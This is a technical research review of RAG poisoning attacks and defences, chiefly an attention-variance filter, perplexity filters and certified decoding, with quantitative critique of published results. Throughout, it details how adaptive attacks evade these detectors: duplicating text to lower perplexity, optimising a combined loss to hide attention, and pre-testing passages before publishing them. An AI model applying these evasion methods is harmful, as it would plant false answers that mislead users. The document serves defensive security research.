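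Averaging the results for three models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o) and three datasets shows how much depends on the attack:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, perplexity filter | ASR, AV Filter, α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 43.6% | 15.9% | 7.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 18.9% | 20.1% | 6.8% |
| Paradox | 35.2% | 38.0% | 3.7% |

Paradox is another attack that relies on false content. Against PoisonedRAG, the perplexity filter raised the attack success rate in eight of nine settings. The increases were at most 2.2 points, so each could be chance, but the filter could plausibly have caused them. If a filter always removes one passage and misses the poisoned one, only eight benign passages remain to outweigh it instead of nine.

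On Natural Questions, the perplexity filter cut the attack success rate of planted instructions to between 1.8% and 6.4%, compared with 5.8% to 11.4% for the AV Filter. The perplexity filter's rate was lower for all three models, perhaps because the wording of an instruction is unusual enough for perplexity to detect. On the two versions of RealtimeQA, though, the AV Filter did better with every model.

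The test may have somewhat understated the perplexity filter's effectiveness, because Choudhary and colleagues repeated each false claim within its passage, and a language model can easily predict the second copy from the first. If the first copy has a perplexity of 30 and the second has 1.1, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 5.7. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested this effect deliberately on 100 malicious documents and 100 clean ones. A single copy of the malicious text had a higher perplexity than clean text, but duplicating it once lowered its perplexity into the clean range. This trick would not work against every defence, since an operator could look for repeated text directly, but it takes the attacker almost no effort and requires no access to the model.

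*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, which introduces an attack for use when the attacker does not know the query, gives a seemingly much more favourable result for perplexity filters. It states that earlier attacks differ so sharply from benign text that a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of at least 0.9 against them. The choice of attack could explain most of the disagreement, because a filter will score very well against passages containing strings from a token-level search but poorly against fluent passages written by a language model.

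The same attack name can cover both kinds of text. Qian puts the perplexity of PoisonedRAG's passages above 150, which would make them easy to filter. In the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker optimises the part of the passage that gets it retrieved. Choudhary and colleagues print an example passage that omits this part and contains only the false account, in fluent prose. The two studies may therefore have scored quite different passages.

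A high AUC can overstate how well the filter works, because AUC is based on comparing one manipulated text with one clean text, while the filter has to pick out one passage from ten. If the log perplexities follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 means that the poisoned passage has the highest perplexity in only about 61% of sets, so the filter would leave it for the model to read in almost four sets out of ten.

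### Adding up the probabilities behind an answer

The decoding form of Certified Robust RAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, uses next-token probabilities to write the answer rather than to judge the passages. The model reads each passage separately, together with the query and the response so far, and computes its probabilities for the next token. The system adds up each token's probabilities across passages, writes the token with the highest total, and repeats until the answer is complete. It ignores passages that make the model almost certain to reply "I don't know".

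Suppose that five of the ten passages about the Sagrada Familia drop out in this way, leaving four benign passages and the poisoned one. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

| Passage | Probability of "5" | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Benign A | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Benign B | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Benign C | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Benign D | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Benign total | 2.60 | 0.40 |
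| Poisoned | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Overall total | 2.61 | 1.38 |

The system writes "5". The attacker could not have changed this by rewording the poisoned passage. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the passage can at worst add 1 to "3" and nothing to "5", and "5" leads by 2.2 among the benign passages. If only C and D had been available, the lead would have been 0.85, and the poisoned passage would have changed the answer to "3", with a total of 1.23 against 1.11 for "5".

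For short answers, no attack can change the answer if, at every step, the leading token's margin among the benign passages exceeds the number of poisoned passages. This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages contain and wherever they appear, even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the query. Making the text fluent or keeping its attention low does not help the attacker, because the system does not check for either.

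Longer answers, such as biographies, need a modified method because they can be phrased in many ways and the margins are often small. When the margin does not exceed a set value, the system writes the token the model would have chosen without any passages, which the attacker's text cannot change at that step. Xiang and colleagues can then trace every response an attacker could cause, branching wherever the attacker could switch the output between the leading token and the one chosen without passages. They base the guarantee on the worst of these responses.

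A larger required margin strengthens the guarantee, but the defence then makes less use of the passages. A second language model scored the quality of biographies written by Mistral-7B out of 100. Without an attack, the score was 78.4 with no defence, 71.2 with a required margin of 1 and 63.4 with a margin of 4. Raising the margin from 1 to 4 increased the guaranteed score from about 46 to 51.

For short answers, the guarantee covers only a minority of queries. With one poisoned passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 29% to 37% of queries, depending on the model and dataset. Without an attack, the system answered 53% to 62% correctly. A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also mentions a wrong one. The uncertified queries have no guarantee, either because too few benign passages supported the answer or because the model was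 wrong anyway. An operator cannot check whether a particular query is covered while the system is running, because that requires knowing which passages are benign and what the right answer is.

Against fixed attacks, Choudhary and colleagues found that the decoding form blocked about as many target answers as the AV Filter but gave fewer correct ones. The averages for four open models and two attacks on the two short-answer datasets, with passages from Google Search, are as follows:

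| Defence | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 38.9% |
| AV Filter, α = ∞ | 6.7% | 54.2% |
| Decoding form of Certified Robust RAG | 6.8% | 47.0% |

The extra computation is modest because each call handles only one passage. Xiang and colleagues measured running times between 1.2 and 2.9 times those of the undefended system. The larger practical obstacle is that the operator needs the model's full set of next-token probabilities, so the comparison leaves out GPT-4o.

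### Attacks that also optimise for low perplexity

A perplexity filter offers no comparable guarantee, so its value against an informed attacker depends on how much an attack loses by becoming fluent. Jain and colleagues investigated this by changing what GCG minimises:

loss = (1 − *w*) × (loss for the attacker's target output) + *w* × (perplexity loss).

Raising *w* gives more weight to fluency. At *w* = 0.1, almost all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that value, the attack was hardly more effective than the harmful request with no GCG string, and it did worse at higher values of *w*. The search couldn't find strings that were both fluent and effective.

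With *w* still at 0.1, however, 10-token strings succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for 20-token strings. The attackers in this test had clearly not found the best available settings. Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of text optimisers at the time and left open whether better ones would defeat the filter.

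The filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary user instructions in its plain form and 9% in its windowed form. Jain and colleagues judged that losing about one benign query in ten was untenable and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

Two years later, a better search method reversed the result. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, studied models that use tools such as email and read instructions planted in the tools' output. They generated their strings with AutoDAN, which chooses tokens from left to right so that each one follows naturally from the text before it. (Another attack, based on a genetic algorithm, has the same name.) The results on 100 test cases were:

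| Attack | ASR, Vicuna-7B | ASR, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction alone, no defence | 56% | 9% |
| Instruction with GCG string, perplexity filter | 24% | 22% |
| Instruction with AutoDAN string, perplexity filter | 76% | 61% |

The perplexity filter detected 65% of the attacks that used GCG strings and about 1% of those that used AutoDAN. It detected none of the planted instructions without an added string, because Zhan and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among those instructions. An attacker whose plain instruction already works doesn't need to optimise anything to evade such a filter.

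The attack evidently remained highly effective despite the fluency requirement, but these figures do not show exactly how much the requirement weakened it, because the two search methods differ in other ways. Zhan and colleagues tested only a filter that scores the whole text, whereas Jain and colleagues' attackers had the most difficulty with the windowed version. Zhan and colleagues' attackers also had complete access to both the agent and the filter.

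For poisoned passages in RAG, the closest evidence comes from Qian, whose attack operates under a fixed perplexity budget of 50. The attacker takes a real passage on the query's topic and replaces tokens to keep it close to the query, rejecting any version above the budget. A language model then writes a sentence that works the target answer into the passage. Qian compared this with earlier attacks on Natural Questions, using one poisoned passage per query:

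| Attack | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-GCG | 62.8% | Above 150 |
| SilentRetrieval | 57.5% | 32.4 |
| PoisonedRAG | 48.2% | Above 150 |

Joint-GCG is a token-level search that targets the retriever and the answering model together. The comparison counts an attack as successful if GPT-4 judges that the response endorses the target answer, which is stricter than checking whether the answer appears. SilentRetrieval with the budget came within about five points of Joint-GCG's success rate and beat PoisonedRAG, even though its mean perplexity was close to the benign mean of 28.4. The comparison doesn't show how much the budget reduces the success rate, because the three attacks use different methods and SilentRetrieval without the budget isn't included.

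Scoring the passages with a different model would not help the defender much. The attacker measured perplexity with GPT-2, yet 91.3% of the accepted passages also passed a threshold based on Llama 2. Defences that restrict a passage's influence worked better. A combination of methods that included processing passages separately cut the attack's success rate to 25.6%, though it took six times as long to answer.

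Attackers can also train for fluency. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write poisoned text and gives it a higher reward for lower perplexity. It reports that this reward is still needed to produce natural text with few grammatical errors, which suggests that a model trained only to make attacks succeed comes to use odd wording. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that requiring fluency no longer prevents an attack from working.

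### The untested case

None of these attacks is designed to hide the probabilities behind the answer. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Choudhary and colleagues urge attackers to analyse both attention patterns and next-token probabilities to avoid leaving detectable traces. But attention is the only signal their adaptive attacks are optimised to hide. One part of the objective raises the probability of the target answer, and the other reduces the variance of attention across passages. Choudhary and colleagues never test whether an attacker can hide next-token probabilities.

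Their results on attention cannot fill this gap, because an attack may affect the two signals differently. In the earlier example, the poisoned passage raised the probability of "3" from 0.08 to 0.55. A search that raised it to 0.95 might fool a detector that looks for probability split between two answers. It would also move the probability further from what the benign passages produce by themselves, so a detector that removed each passage and compared the results would have a larger change to detect.

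The perplexity of the adaptive passages is equally uncertain. Choudhary and colleagues generated some of them with GCG, using an objective that does not reward fluency. Hiding from the AV Filter may therefore have made those passages easier for a perplexity filter to catch, but they did not test this. An attacker facing both filters would need a passage that is fluent, draws little attention and still produces the target answer. The success rates for any two of these requirements do not determine how often a search could meet all three.

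## How an adaptive attack lowers the attention its text receives

To get past the AV Filter, an attacker needs a passage that draws little attention but still makes the model give the target answer. Choudhary and colleagues combine these two requirements into a single number, called a loss, and search for the wording that makes it as small as possible:

loss = *L*₁ + λ*L*₂.

*L*₁ falls as the target answer becomes more probable, and *L*₂ falls as attention becomes more even across the passages. The weight λ sets how much evenness counts.

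### What the two terms measure

*L*₁ is the cross-entropy loss for the target answer. For an answer of *m* tokens, its usual form is

*L*₁ = −(1/*m*) × Σⱼ log *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token *j* of the target answer after reading the passages, the query and the answer's earlier tokens. This is the logarithm of the target answer's perplexity. In the Sagrada Familia example, "3" had an invented probability of 0.08 without the poisoned passage and 0.55 with it, so *L*₁ would fall from 2.53 to 0.60. It reaches zero only when the model is certain to give the target answer.

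*L*₂ is the variance of NPAS across the retrieved passages, which the AV Filter compares with its threshold of 26.2. The attacker can edit only the poisoned passage, but each edit can change all ten passages' shares of attention because the shares must add up to 100%.

Minimising *L*₂ alone would favour edits that make the attack fail, because NPAS depends on the response the model writes. If an edit makes Llama 2 answer "5" instead of "3", its attention will probably shift to the benign passages that support 5, and the variance will drop because the attack has failed. *L*₁ penalises such edits because it rises when the target answer becomes less probable.

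### Choosing λ

The two terms have very different scales. *L*₁ is usually a single-digit number, while *L*₂ is in squared percentage points and can exceed 100. Here are three candidate passages with invented probabilities and shares of attention, assuming that the nine benign passages have equal shares:

| Candidate | Probability of target answer | Share of attention | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Loss at λ = 0.01 | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
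|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 35% | 0.22 | 69.4 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 69.7 |
| B | 0.45 | 24% | 0.80 | 21.8 | 1.02 | 2.98 | 22.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 12% | 3.91 | 0.4 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 4.36 |

At λ = 0.01, the search selects A, which is the most persuasive, but the filter removes it because its variance is far above the threshold. At λ = 1, the search selects C, which passes easily but has almost no effect on the answer. The search selects B only at λ = 0.1. B passes the filter and can still produce the target answer, provided that no other answer has a probability above 0.45.

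Choudhary and colleagues tried these same three values of λ on RealtimeQA, using Llama 2 and the GCG search method, and 0.1 gave the highest ASR. They then used 0.1 in all their other adaptive tests, including those with Mistral-7B and a different search method. Since the values were a factor of ten apart and they tuned λ in only one setting, another value may work better in the other settings. Their results could understate how effective this objective can be.

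### How the search proceeds

The search starts from a passage that already works, in this case a false claim from PoisonedRAG. *L*₁ is usually low at the start, so the search mainly has to reduce *L*₂.

At each step, the attacker places the current candidate among the benign passages, has the model answer the query, and calculates both terms of the loss. If the loss is the lowest so far, the attacker saves the candidate. The search method then generates a new version. This repeats for up to 100 steps, or until the variance falls below the filter's threshold. Choudhary and colleagues plotted the loss for one randomly chosen RealtimeQA query and attributed its decline to the falling variance.

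The attack may be weaker than it needs to be because its search orders the passages differently from the AV Filter. The search always puts the poisoned passage last, and the published algorithm computes the variance in that order. The AV Filter first sorts the passages by attention, so a candidate whose variance is just below 26.2 during the search could exceed 26.2 when the filter runs. The model also answers from the sorted passages, which could change its answer.

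The stopping rule has a similar problem. It checks only the variance, but the algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest total loss. Suppose one candidate has *L*₁ = 0.5 and *L*₂ = 30, for a loss of 3.5 at λ = 0.1. If the next has *L*₁ = 1.6 and *L*₂ = 25, its variance is low enough to end the search, but its loss is 4.1. Taken literally, the procedure would return the first candidate, which the filter removes. Choudhary and colleagues do not say how they handled this or how often it happened.

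### Replacing tokens and rewriting passages

Choudhary and colleagues adapted two jailbreak methods to generate new versions of the passage. One was GCG, a gradient-guided token search. It requires the model's parameters and a backward pass through the network at each step, and it can turn a fluent false claim into partial gibberish.

The other was AutoDAN, in its genetic-algorithm version rather than the left-to-right version that Zhan and colleagues used against perplexity filters. A genetic algorithm scores a group of candidates, then creates the next group by recombining and altering the best ones. Because AutoDAN works with words and sentences, its passages should stay closer to ordinary prose.

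A genetic algorithm can work without gradients because it needs only a score for each candidate, but the score in this attack includes *L*₂, which requires the model's attention weights. An attacker who can see only a model's written answers could not compute *L*₂ for that model, whichever method proposed the candidates. Avoiding gradients also did not make the attack fast, since both methods took hours per query.

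### Why the answer's words are hard to hide

Deleting the words that state the target answer lowers *L*₂ but raises *L*₁. If an attacker keeps those words, how far they can reduce attention depends partly on how much of the attention falls on the rest of the passage.

In the earlier example, the poisoned passage received 0.25 of the model's attention and the nine benign passages together received 0.36. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.25 fell on the words that carry the answer and 0.10 on the other words. If attention to the remaining text stayed the same after each edit, the results at α = ∞ would be:

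| Edit to the poisoned passage | Attention on answer words | Attention on other words | Passage's NPAS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.10 | 41% | Removed |
| Delete the answer words | 0 | 0.10 | 22% | Passes, with little effect |
| Delete the other words | 0.15 | 0 | 29% | Removed |
| Delete the other words and reword the answer | 0.12 | 0 | 25% | Passes |

These figures are invented, and a real passage cannot consist of answer words alone. Still, they suggest that the attacker may not need to hide the answer completely. If the attacker trims everything else, cutting the attention on the answer words by one fifth would be enough. Trimming helps only when the filter counts every token, as it did in the adaptive tests. GCG cannot trim text directly because it swaps tokens without removing any, but it can swap in background words that draw less attention.

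Whether the attack still works depends on how quickly the probability of the target answer falls as attention to the attack's text falls. The two could be closely linked. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Eyes-on-Me* that attention in some heads had a correlation above 0.9 with the probability of the attacker's output, so they optimised poisoned text to attract attention rather than avoid it.

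However, only a small subset of heads showed such a strong link, whereas NPAS averages over all of them. The version of Llama 2 that Choudhary and colleagues used has 1,024 heads. Suppose every head gives the same total attention to the retrieved passages. If 50 influential heads gave 60% of it to the poisoned passage and the other 974 gave 8%, the passage's NPAS would be only 10.5%. The passage could then keep most of its influence with a score that the filter treats as normal. It is unknown whether a search can find such text, since Choudhary and colleagues did not examine how their adaptive passages affected individual heads.

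The conflict may also be weaker when no single passage has to state the answer. The InceptionRAG attack of Zhang and colleagues splits the false claim between two passages, so the model has to infer the answer. It still succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions queries with the AV Filter in place, although controlling two passages in ten is itself an advantage.

Experiments on a different kind of poisoning suggest that hiding from a detector does not always weaken an attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that removes poisoned examples from the training data of models that handle both images and text. Adapting attacks to evade the filter made some of them less effective. But when an attack called TGB was adapted, the share of its poisoned examples that the filter caught fell from 100% to 12.67%, and its average success rate without a defence rose from 26.46% to 33.88%. This filter does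 not use a language model's attention to retrieved passages, so the results cannot show how much evading the AV Filter would weaken an attack.

### Why the result fits only one situation

Whether an optimised passage's share of attention is low depends on the nine passages around it. Suppose the attacker reduces the poisoned passage's attention to 0.12, while the benign passages together receive 0.36. The poisoned passage's NPAS is then 25%, just low enough to pass.

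If the search engine then replaces some of the benign passages with less relevant ones, their combined attention might fall to 0.27. The poisoned passage's NPAS would rise to 31% and the variance to about 48, so the filter would remove it, even though the attacker's text had not changed. If the new passages are more relevant, their combined attention might rise to 0.48. The poisoned passage's NPAS would fall to 20%, and it would pass the filter more easily. But the model would also have more evidence for the correct answer, so it would be less likely to give the target answer.

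Changing the query can have similar effects. Asking about the towers in different words may retrieve different passages. Even with the same passages, the model might reply with a full sentence rather than a number. NPAS adds up the attention from every token in the response, so the extra words could shift attention toward passages unrelated to the number.

Changing the model changes almost everything the attacker measured. A different model may split the passage into different tokens, and its attention heads will distribute attention differently. This could especially weaken text from GCG, which selects each token for its effect on one model.

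Choudhary and colleagues describe their attacks as highly dependent on the query, the model and the benign passages, but they don't report how often an optimised passage still works when one of these changes. Chen and colleagues do report transfer between models: text optimised to attract attention on one set of models also worked on others without further optimisation. However, their attack benefits from any increase in attention, while an attack on the AV Filter has to keep attention low enough to pass and high enough to change the answer. This narrower range would probably be harder to hit on an unfamiliar model.

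### How well hidden the passage needs to be

The difficulty of hiding a passage depends on the attacker's goal. The easiest goal is to pass one known threshold, as in Choudhary and colleagues' attack. The attacker knows that the filter measures the variance of NPAS with α = ∞ and a threshold of 26.2, and the search stops once the variance is low enough.

The poisoned passage doesn't always need to pass the threshold. At ε = 0.1, the filter removes at most one passage, so it keeps the poisoned passage if a benign one scores higher. The published objective does not aim for this, but it could happen by chance when one benign passage is much more relevant than the others.

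A harder goal is to make the poisoned set statistically indistinguishable from a clean one. Two sets can have the same variance and still look quite different:

| Set | Shares of attention | Variance | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prominent passage | One at 25%, nine at 8.3% | 25 | 25% |
| Two levels of relevance | Five at 15%, five at 5% | 25 | 15% |

The AV Filter passes both, but a detector that also measured the largest share, or the gap between the top two passages, could tell them apart. To match clean sets, the attacker would have to reproduce the usual values of all such measurements, including the variance. Because the threshold lies above the clean average, a poisoned set that barely passes still has unusually high variance. A search that stops as soon as the set passes will tend to produce variances just below the threshold, and an operator who examined many queries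 together might notice the cluster.

The objective gives the attacker only a weak incentive to lower the poisoned passage's share further. If the benign passages have equal shares, lowering the poisoned passage's share from 35% to 34% reduces *L*₂ by 5.4, but lowering it from 15% to 14% reduces *L*₂ by only 1. At λ = 0.1, the second reduction lowers the loss by 0.1. A drop of about 10% in the probability of a one-token target answer would cancel out that gain.

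A detector is hardest to evade when the attacker does not know what it measures, because the attacker cannot write a term for an unknown quantity. Even a small change to the AV Filter could matter. Suppose an optimised passage receives 0.12 of the attention, with 0.09 on its five most attended tokens, and each benign passage receives 0.04, with 0.02 on its top five. At α = ∞, the filter counts all tokens, so the poisoned passage has 25% of the counted attention and passes. At α = 5, the filter counts only the top five tokens in each passage, so the poisoned passage has 33% and is removed. Choudhary and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only against α = ∞, so their results do not show how well the optimised passages would fare against other settings.

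Keeping a detector's statistic secret may not protect it for long, since an attacker can guess or learn what it measures. An attacker may also know most of a defence and approximate the rest. *RAGSentinel* (2026) introduces a defence that compares vector representations of the retrieved passages, and considers attackers who know its whole algorithm but not which encoder produces the vectors. For each query, these attackers generate 50 poisoned passages with PoisonedRAG, score them with a substitute encoder, and choose the one that seems most likely to pass.

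When the AV Filter protects GPT-4o, it takes its attention weights from another model, and an attacker may not know which one. Choudhary and colleagues chose Mistral-7B at random. An attacker who didn't know this would have to guess the model and optimise the passage against it, or find wording that draws little attention in several open models while still changing GPT-4o's answer.

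## Success rates and costs of the attacks on the attention filter

Choudhary and colleagues ran their adaptive attack against the AV Filter in twelve settings. The model gave the target answer on 10% to 35% of queries, depending on the setting, with an average of 22.08%. In the same settings, unoptimised PoisonedRAG passages had an ASR of 3.6% to 12.6% against the filter, so optimisation appears to have roughly tripled the ASR. However, much of the increase may come from the choice of queries, and each setting had only 20.

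### The twelve results

The settings combine two models, two search methods and three datasets, with passages from Google Search. Each search started from a PoisonedRAG false claim, and the filter counted every token (α = ∞). Because the searches were slow, Choudhary and colleagues ran each adaptive test once rather than five times. The table gives the ASR in each setting, based on 100 queries for the fixed attack and 20 for the adaptive attacks.

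| Model | Dataset | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, AV Filter | GCG, AV Filter | AutoDAN, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 27.6% | 12.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA | 17.2% | 6.6% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 30.0% | 8.4% | 25% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25% | 15% |
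| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 4.0% | 35% | 25% |

The highest attack success rate (ASR) in the table, 35%, represents 7 successes in 20 queries. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of underlying rates that fit a small sample, runs from 18% to 57%. The lowest ASR, 10%, represents 2 successes in 20, and its interval runs from 3% to 30%. The intervals overlap enough that both results are compatible with the same underlying rate.

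Chance alone could account for all the variation among the twelve adaptive results. If the attack had a 22% chance of success on every query in every setting, on average about 1.6 of the twelve results would be 35% or more and about 1.8 would be 10% or less. Two results actually fell in each range. The data therefore cannot show whether GCG (23% on average) is better than AutoDAN (21%), or whether Mistral-7B (24%) is more vulnerable than Llama 2 (20%). The 35% that Choudhary and colleagues give in their abstract is the highest of twelve noisy figures, so the average is a better guide to how well the attack works.

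The average, 53 successes in 240 attacks, is also uncertain. If the attacks were independent, the interval would be 17% to 28%. But both search methods and both models may have been tested on the same 60 queries. If attacks on the same query always had the same outcome, the interval would widen to between 13% and 34%. The true uncertainty is probably between these extremes.

The attacks also caused failures that are not included in the ASR. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% across the twelve settings, so about 43% of responses gave neither the correct answer nor the target. With GCG on Natural Questions, Llama 2 answered 15% of queries correctly, gave the target answer to 10%, and gave some other response to the remaining 75%. The attacks may not have caused all of these failures, since the model might have failed on some of the queries without an attack.

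Choudhary and colleagues do not report how often the optimised passages got past the filter, so it is unclear whether unsuccessful attacks failed because the filter removed the passage or because the passage survived but no longer persuaded the model. If the filter caught most of the passages, a longer search for lower attention might help the attacker. If most got through but had no effect, the attacker would have to make them more persuasive without increasing the attention they receive.

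### How the choice of queries affects the comparison

For the adaptive tests, Choudhary and colleagues favoured queries on which earlier attacks had succeeded against an undefended system. This saves computing time on hiding passages that would fail even without a filter. But it makes the comparison with the fixed attack misleading, because the fixed attack's figures also include the queries on which it was unlikely to succeed.

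The effect could be large. On multiple-choice RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the fixed attack succeeded on an average of 8.4 out of 100 queries with the filter in place. If all of those were among the 20 queries chosen for the adaptive test, the fixed attack's ASR on those 20 would be 42%, compared with the 20% and 25% that the adaptive attacks achieved. The real figure is probably lower, but 42% is consistent with the published results.

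The filter's detection accuracy gives a fairer baseline because it covers only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, and those queries should resemble the adaptive sample more closely. The next table shows how often the filter failed to remove an unoptimised PoisonedRAG passage in those attacks, alongside the average ASR of the two adaptive searches.

| Model | Dataset | Fixed passages that the filter missed | Adaptive ASR, average of two searches |
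|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 30% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 8% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 29% | 30% |

The averages are 19% and 22%, so on queries that were already vulnerable, an attacker who made no attempt to hide might have done nearly as well as one who spent hours on optimisation. The main exception is Mistral-7B on the two versions of RealtimeQA, where the filter missed very few of the fixed passages but the adaptive attacks succeeded on about a fifth of the queries. This is the best evidence in these results that optimisation helped.

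Even that sign is ambiguous, because a model can give the target answer after the filter has removed the poisoned passage. On the multiple-choice questions, the fixed attack on Mistral-7B succeeded on 30.0% of queries without a defence and 8.4% with the filter. The filter missed 5% of the passages that had succeeded without it, so those passages can account for at most 1.5 of the 8.4 percentage points. The other successes must have come from queries on which the filter removed the passage or the passage had not worked without the filter. The target answer is presumably one of the options, so a model that answers wrongly will sometimes choose it. A control test could measure how often the model gives the target answer when no passage is poisoned.

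The poisoned passage also always came last among the ten in the adaptive tests, whereas its position was random in the fixed tests. Because the models are slightly biased toward later text, the last position could make the passage both more persuasive and harder to hide. It is hard to say which effect was larger, especially since the filter reorders the passages before scoring them.

### Comparison with undefended systems

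In eight of the twelve settings in Choudhary and colleagues' main results, the adaptive attacks had a higher ASR with the filter than fixed PoisonedRAG had with no defence. These results don't support their statement that the adaptive attacks' ASR stays below that of undefended RAG, which would mean that the filter is still worth having against an attacker who knows about it. The gap was largest for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, where GCG reached 35% with the filter and PoisonedRAG reached 9.2% without it. Planted instructions also had a lower undefended ASR in that setting, at 24.6%.

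These results don't show that the filter makes a system more vulnerable, because the undefended figures cover all 100 queries and the adaptive figures cover a sample of 20. Without the filter, a fixed attack would have succeeded on most of the queries where an adaptive attack succeeds. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded against undefended Mistral-7B on an average of 9.2 of the 100 queries. If the adaptive sample included all of them, the undefended ASR on that sample would have been about 46%, higher than the adaptive attack's 35%. For Llama 2 on the same dataset, the equivalent figures are 29% and 10%. On the other datasets, enough attacks succeeded to fill most or all of the sample, so the undefended ASR on it could have been close to 100%.

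The claim may therefore be true on matched queries, but it needs to be tested on them. Dahal and Xiong propose evaluating RAG defences generally by comparing responses to the same queries with and without poisoning, and with and without the defence. For the AV Filter, the comparison would also need optimised and unoptimised versions of each passage, in the same position. Running the undefended system on the 20 chosen queries would have taken very little compute compared with the searches.

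Two conclusions hold despite these problems. First, the filter does not reliably protect the most vulnerable queries, because the model still gave the target answer to about a fifth of them. Second, this particular search failed most of the time, even though the attackers had full access and the queries favoured them. The results cannot show how much of the 22% was due to the optimisation.

### Running times and access

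The searches took between about 6,200 and 18,600 seconds per query. In hours, the average times were:

| Model | Search method | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GCG | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | AutoDAN | 1.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 1.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

At the slowest rate, 20 queries took 4.3 days on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. Choudhary and colleagues report a running time roughly a thousand times that of PoisonedRAG.

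The attack took less than half as long on the multiple-choice questions as on the ordinary version of RealtimeQA, although the benign passages had the same average length. The search's stopping rule may explain this. Clean multiple-choice sets exceed the variance threshold much less often (9% to 11% of the time, against 24% to 26%), so the benign passages leave the attacker less variation to remove before the search can stop.

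Whether these costs would deter an attacker depends on how many queries they target. Across all twelve settings, the average search took 3.3 hours, and each success took 15 hours of computing on average. At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, that is about $10 per attempt and $45 per success. Someone who wants to change the answer to one commercially or politically valuable question could easily afford this. An attacker who wants to poison 10,000 queries would need about 33,000 hours of computing and would still fail on most of them.

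Attackers are probably limited more by access than by computing time. They need the model's attention weights and must know which other passages the system will retrieve. An outsider would rarely have either for a company's assistant that searches private documents. Systems that search the web are more exposed because anyone can submit the query and read roughly the same results. Many RAG systems also use models whose weights are public.

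Even then, the search results may change before the attack. The attacker has to optimise the text, publish it and wait for a search engine to index it, and the other nine passages need to stay much the same throughout. RealtimeQA, the dataset that took longest to attack, consists of questions about current events, for which search results change especially quickly.

### Extreme case or lower bound

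Choudhary and colleagues argue that these attacks are less of a threat because of the resources and access they require. In their lay summary, they conclude that effective attacks requiring few resources remain detectable. On this view, the tests represent an extreme case, and most real attackers would do worse.

This is reasonable for the attacker's knowledge, since few attackers will know the filter, its threshold, the model and all nine benign passages. But the searches were far from extreme. Each ran for at most 100 steps with standard settings, from one starting passage and with one value of λ. A better search may find a working passage where these failed, so the measured ASR is only a lower bound on what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

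This bound appears to be loose. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, the fixed CorruptRAG attack had an ASR of 38.8% against the filter. The adaptive attacks reached only 30% and 20%, even though they were tested on queries chosen for being vulnerable. Every adaptive search started from PoisonedRAG's passages, but an attacker free to choose would presumably have started from CorruptRAG's.

An attacker could also run both search methods and keep whichever passage worked. If both methods were tested on the same 20 queries, the combined ASR for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions would be at least 35%, if GCG succeeded on every query where AutoDAN did, and at most 60%, if they never succeeded on the same query. The average combined ASR across the six combinations of model and dataset would be between 27% and 44%. Running both methods takes twice as much computing but doesn't require improving either one.

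The attacker also does not have to publish the failures. With a copy of the model, the filter and the benign passages, they can test whether each passage produces the target answer before publishing it. If it does not, they can discard it or try again from a different starting point. The 22% is the success rate of these search attempts. The passages that such an attacker published could succeed much more often, provided that the retrieved set stayed the same.

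Nasr and colleagues' tailored searches succeeded against other defences, which gives some reason to expect that better searches would also be more effective against the AV Filter. The filter may be harder to defeat than those defences because a persuasive passage tends to attract attention, but 20 queries and 100 steps are too few to tell.

### Later tests of the filter

Later work gives only indirect evidence of how well the filter resists a stronger search. The InceptionRAG attack of Zhang and colleagues comes closest, since it tries other wordings when the filter blocks a passage. Its attack success rate against the filter was 60.0% to 75.3%, using about 42 model calls per target and no internal signals. Even allowing for the attack's second poisoned passage, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that effective attacks that need little computation remain detectable.

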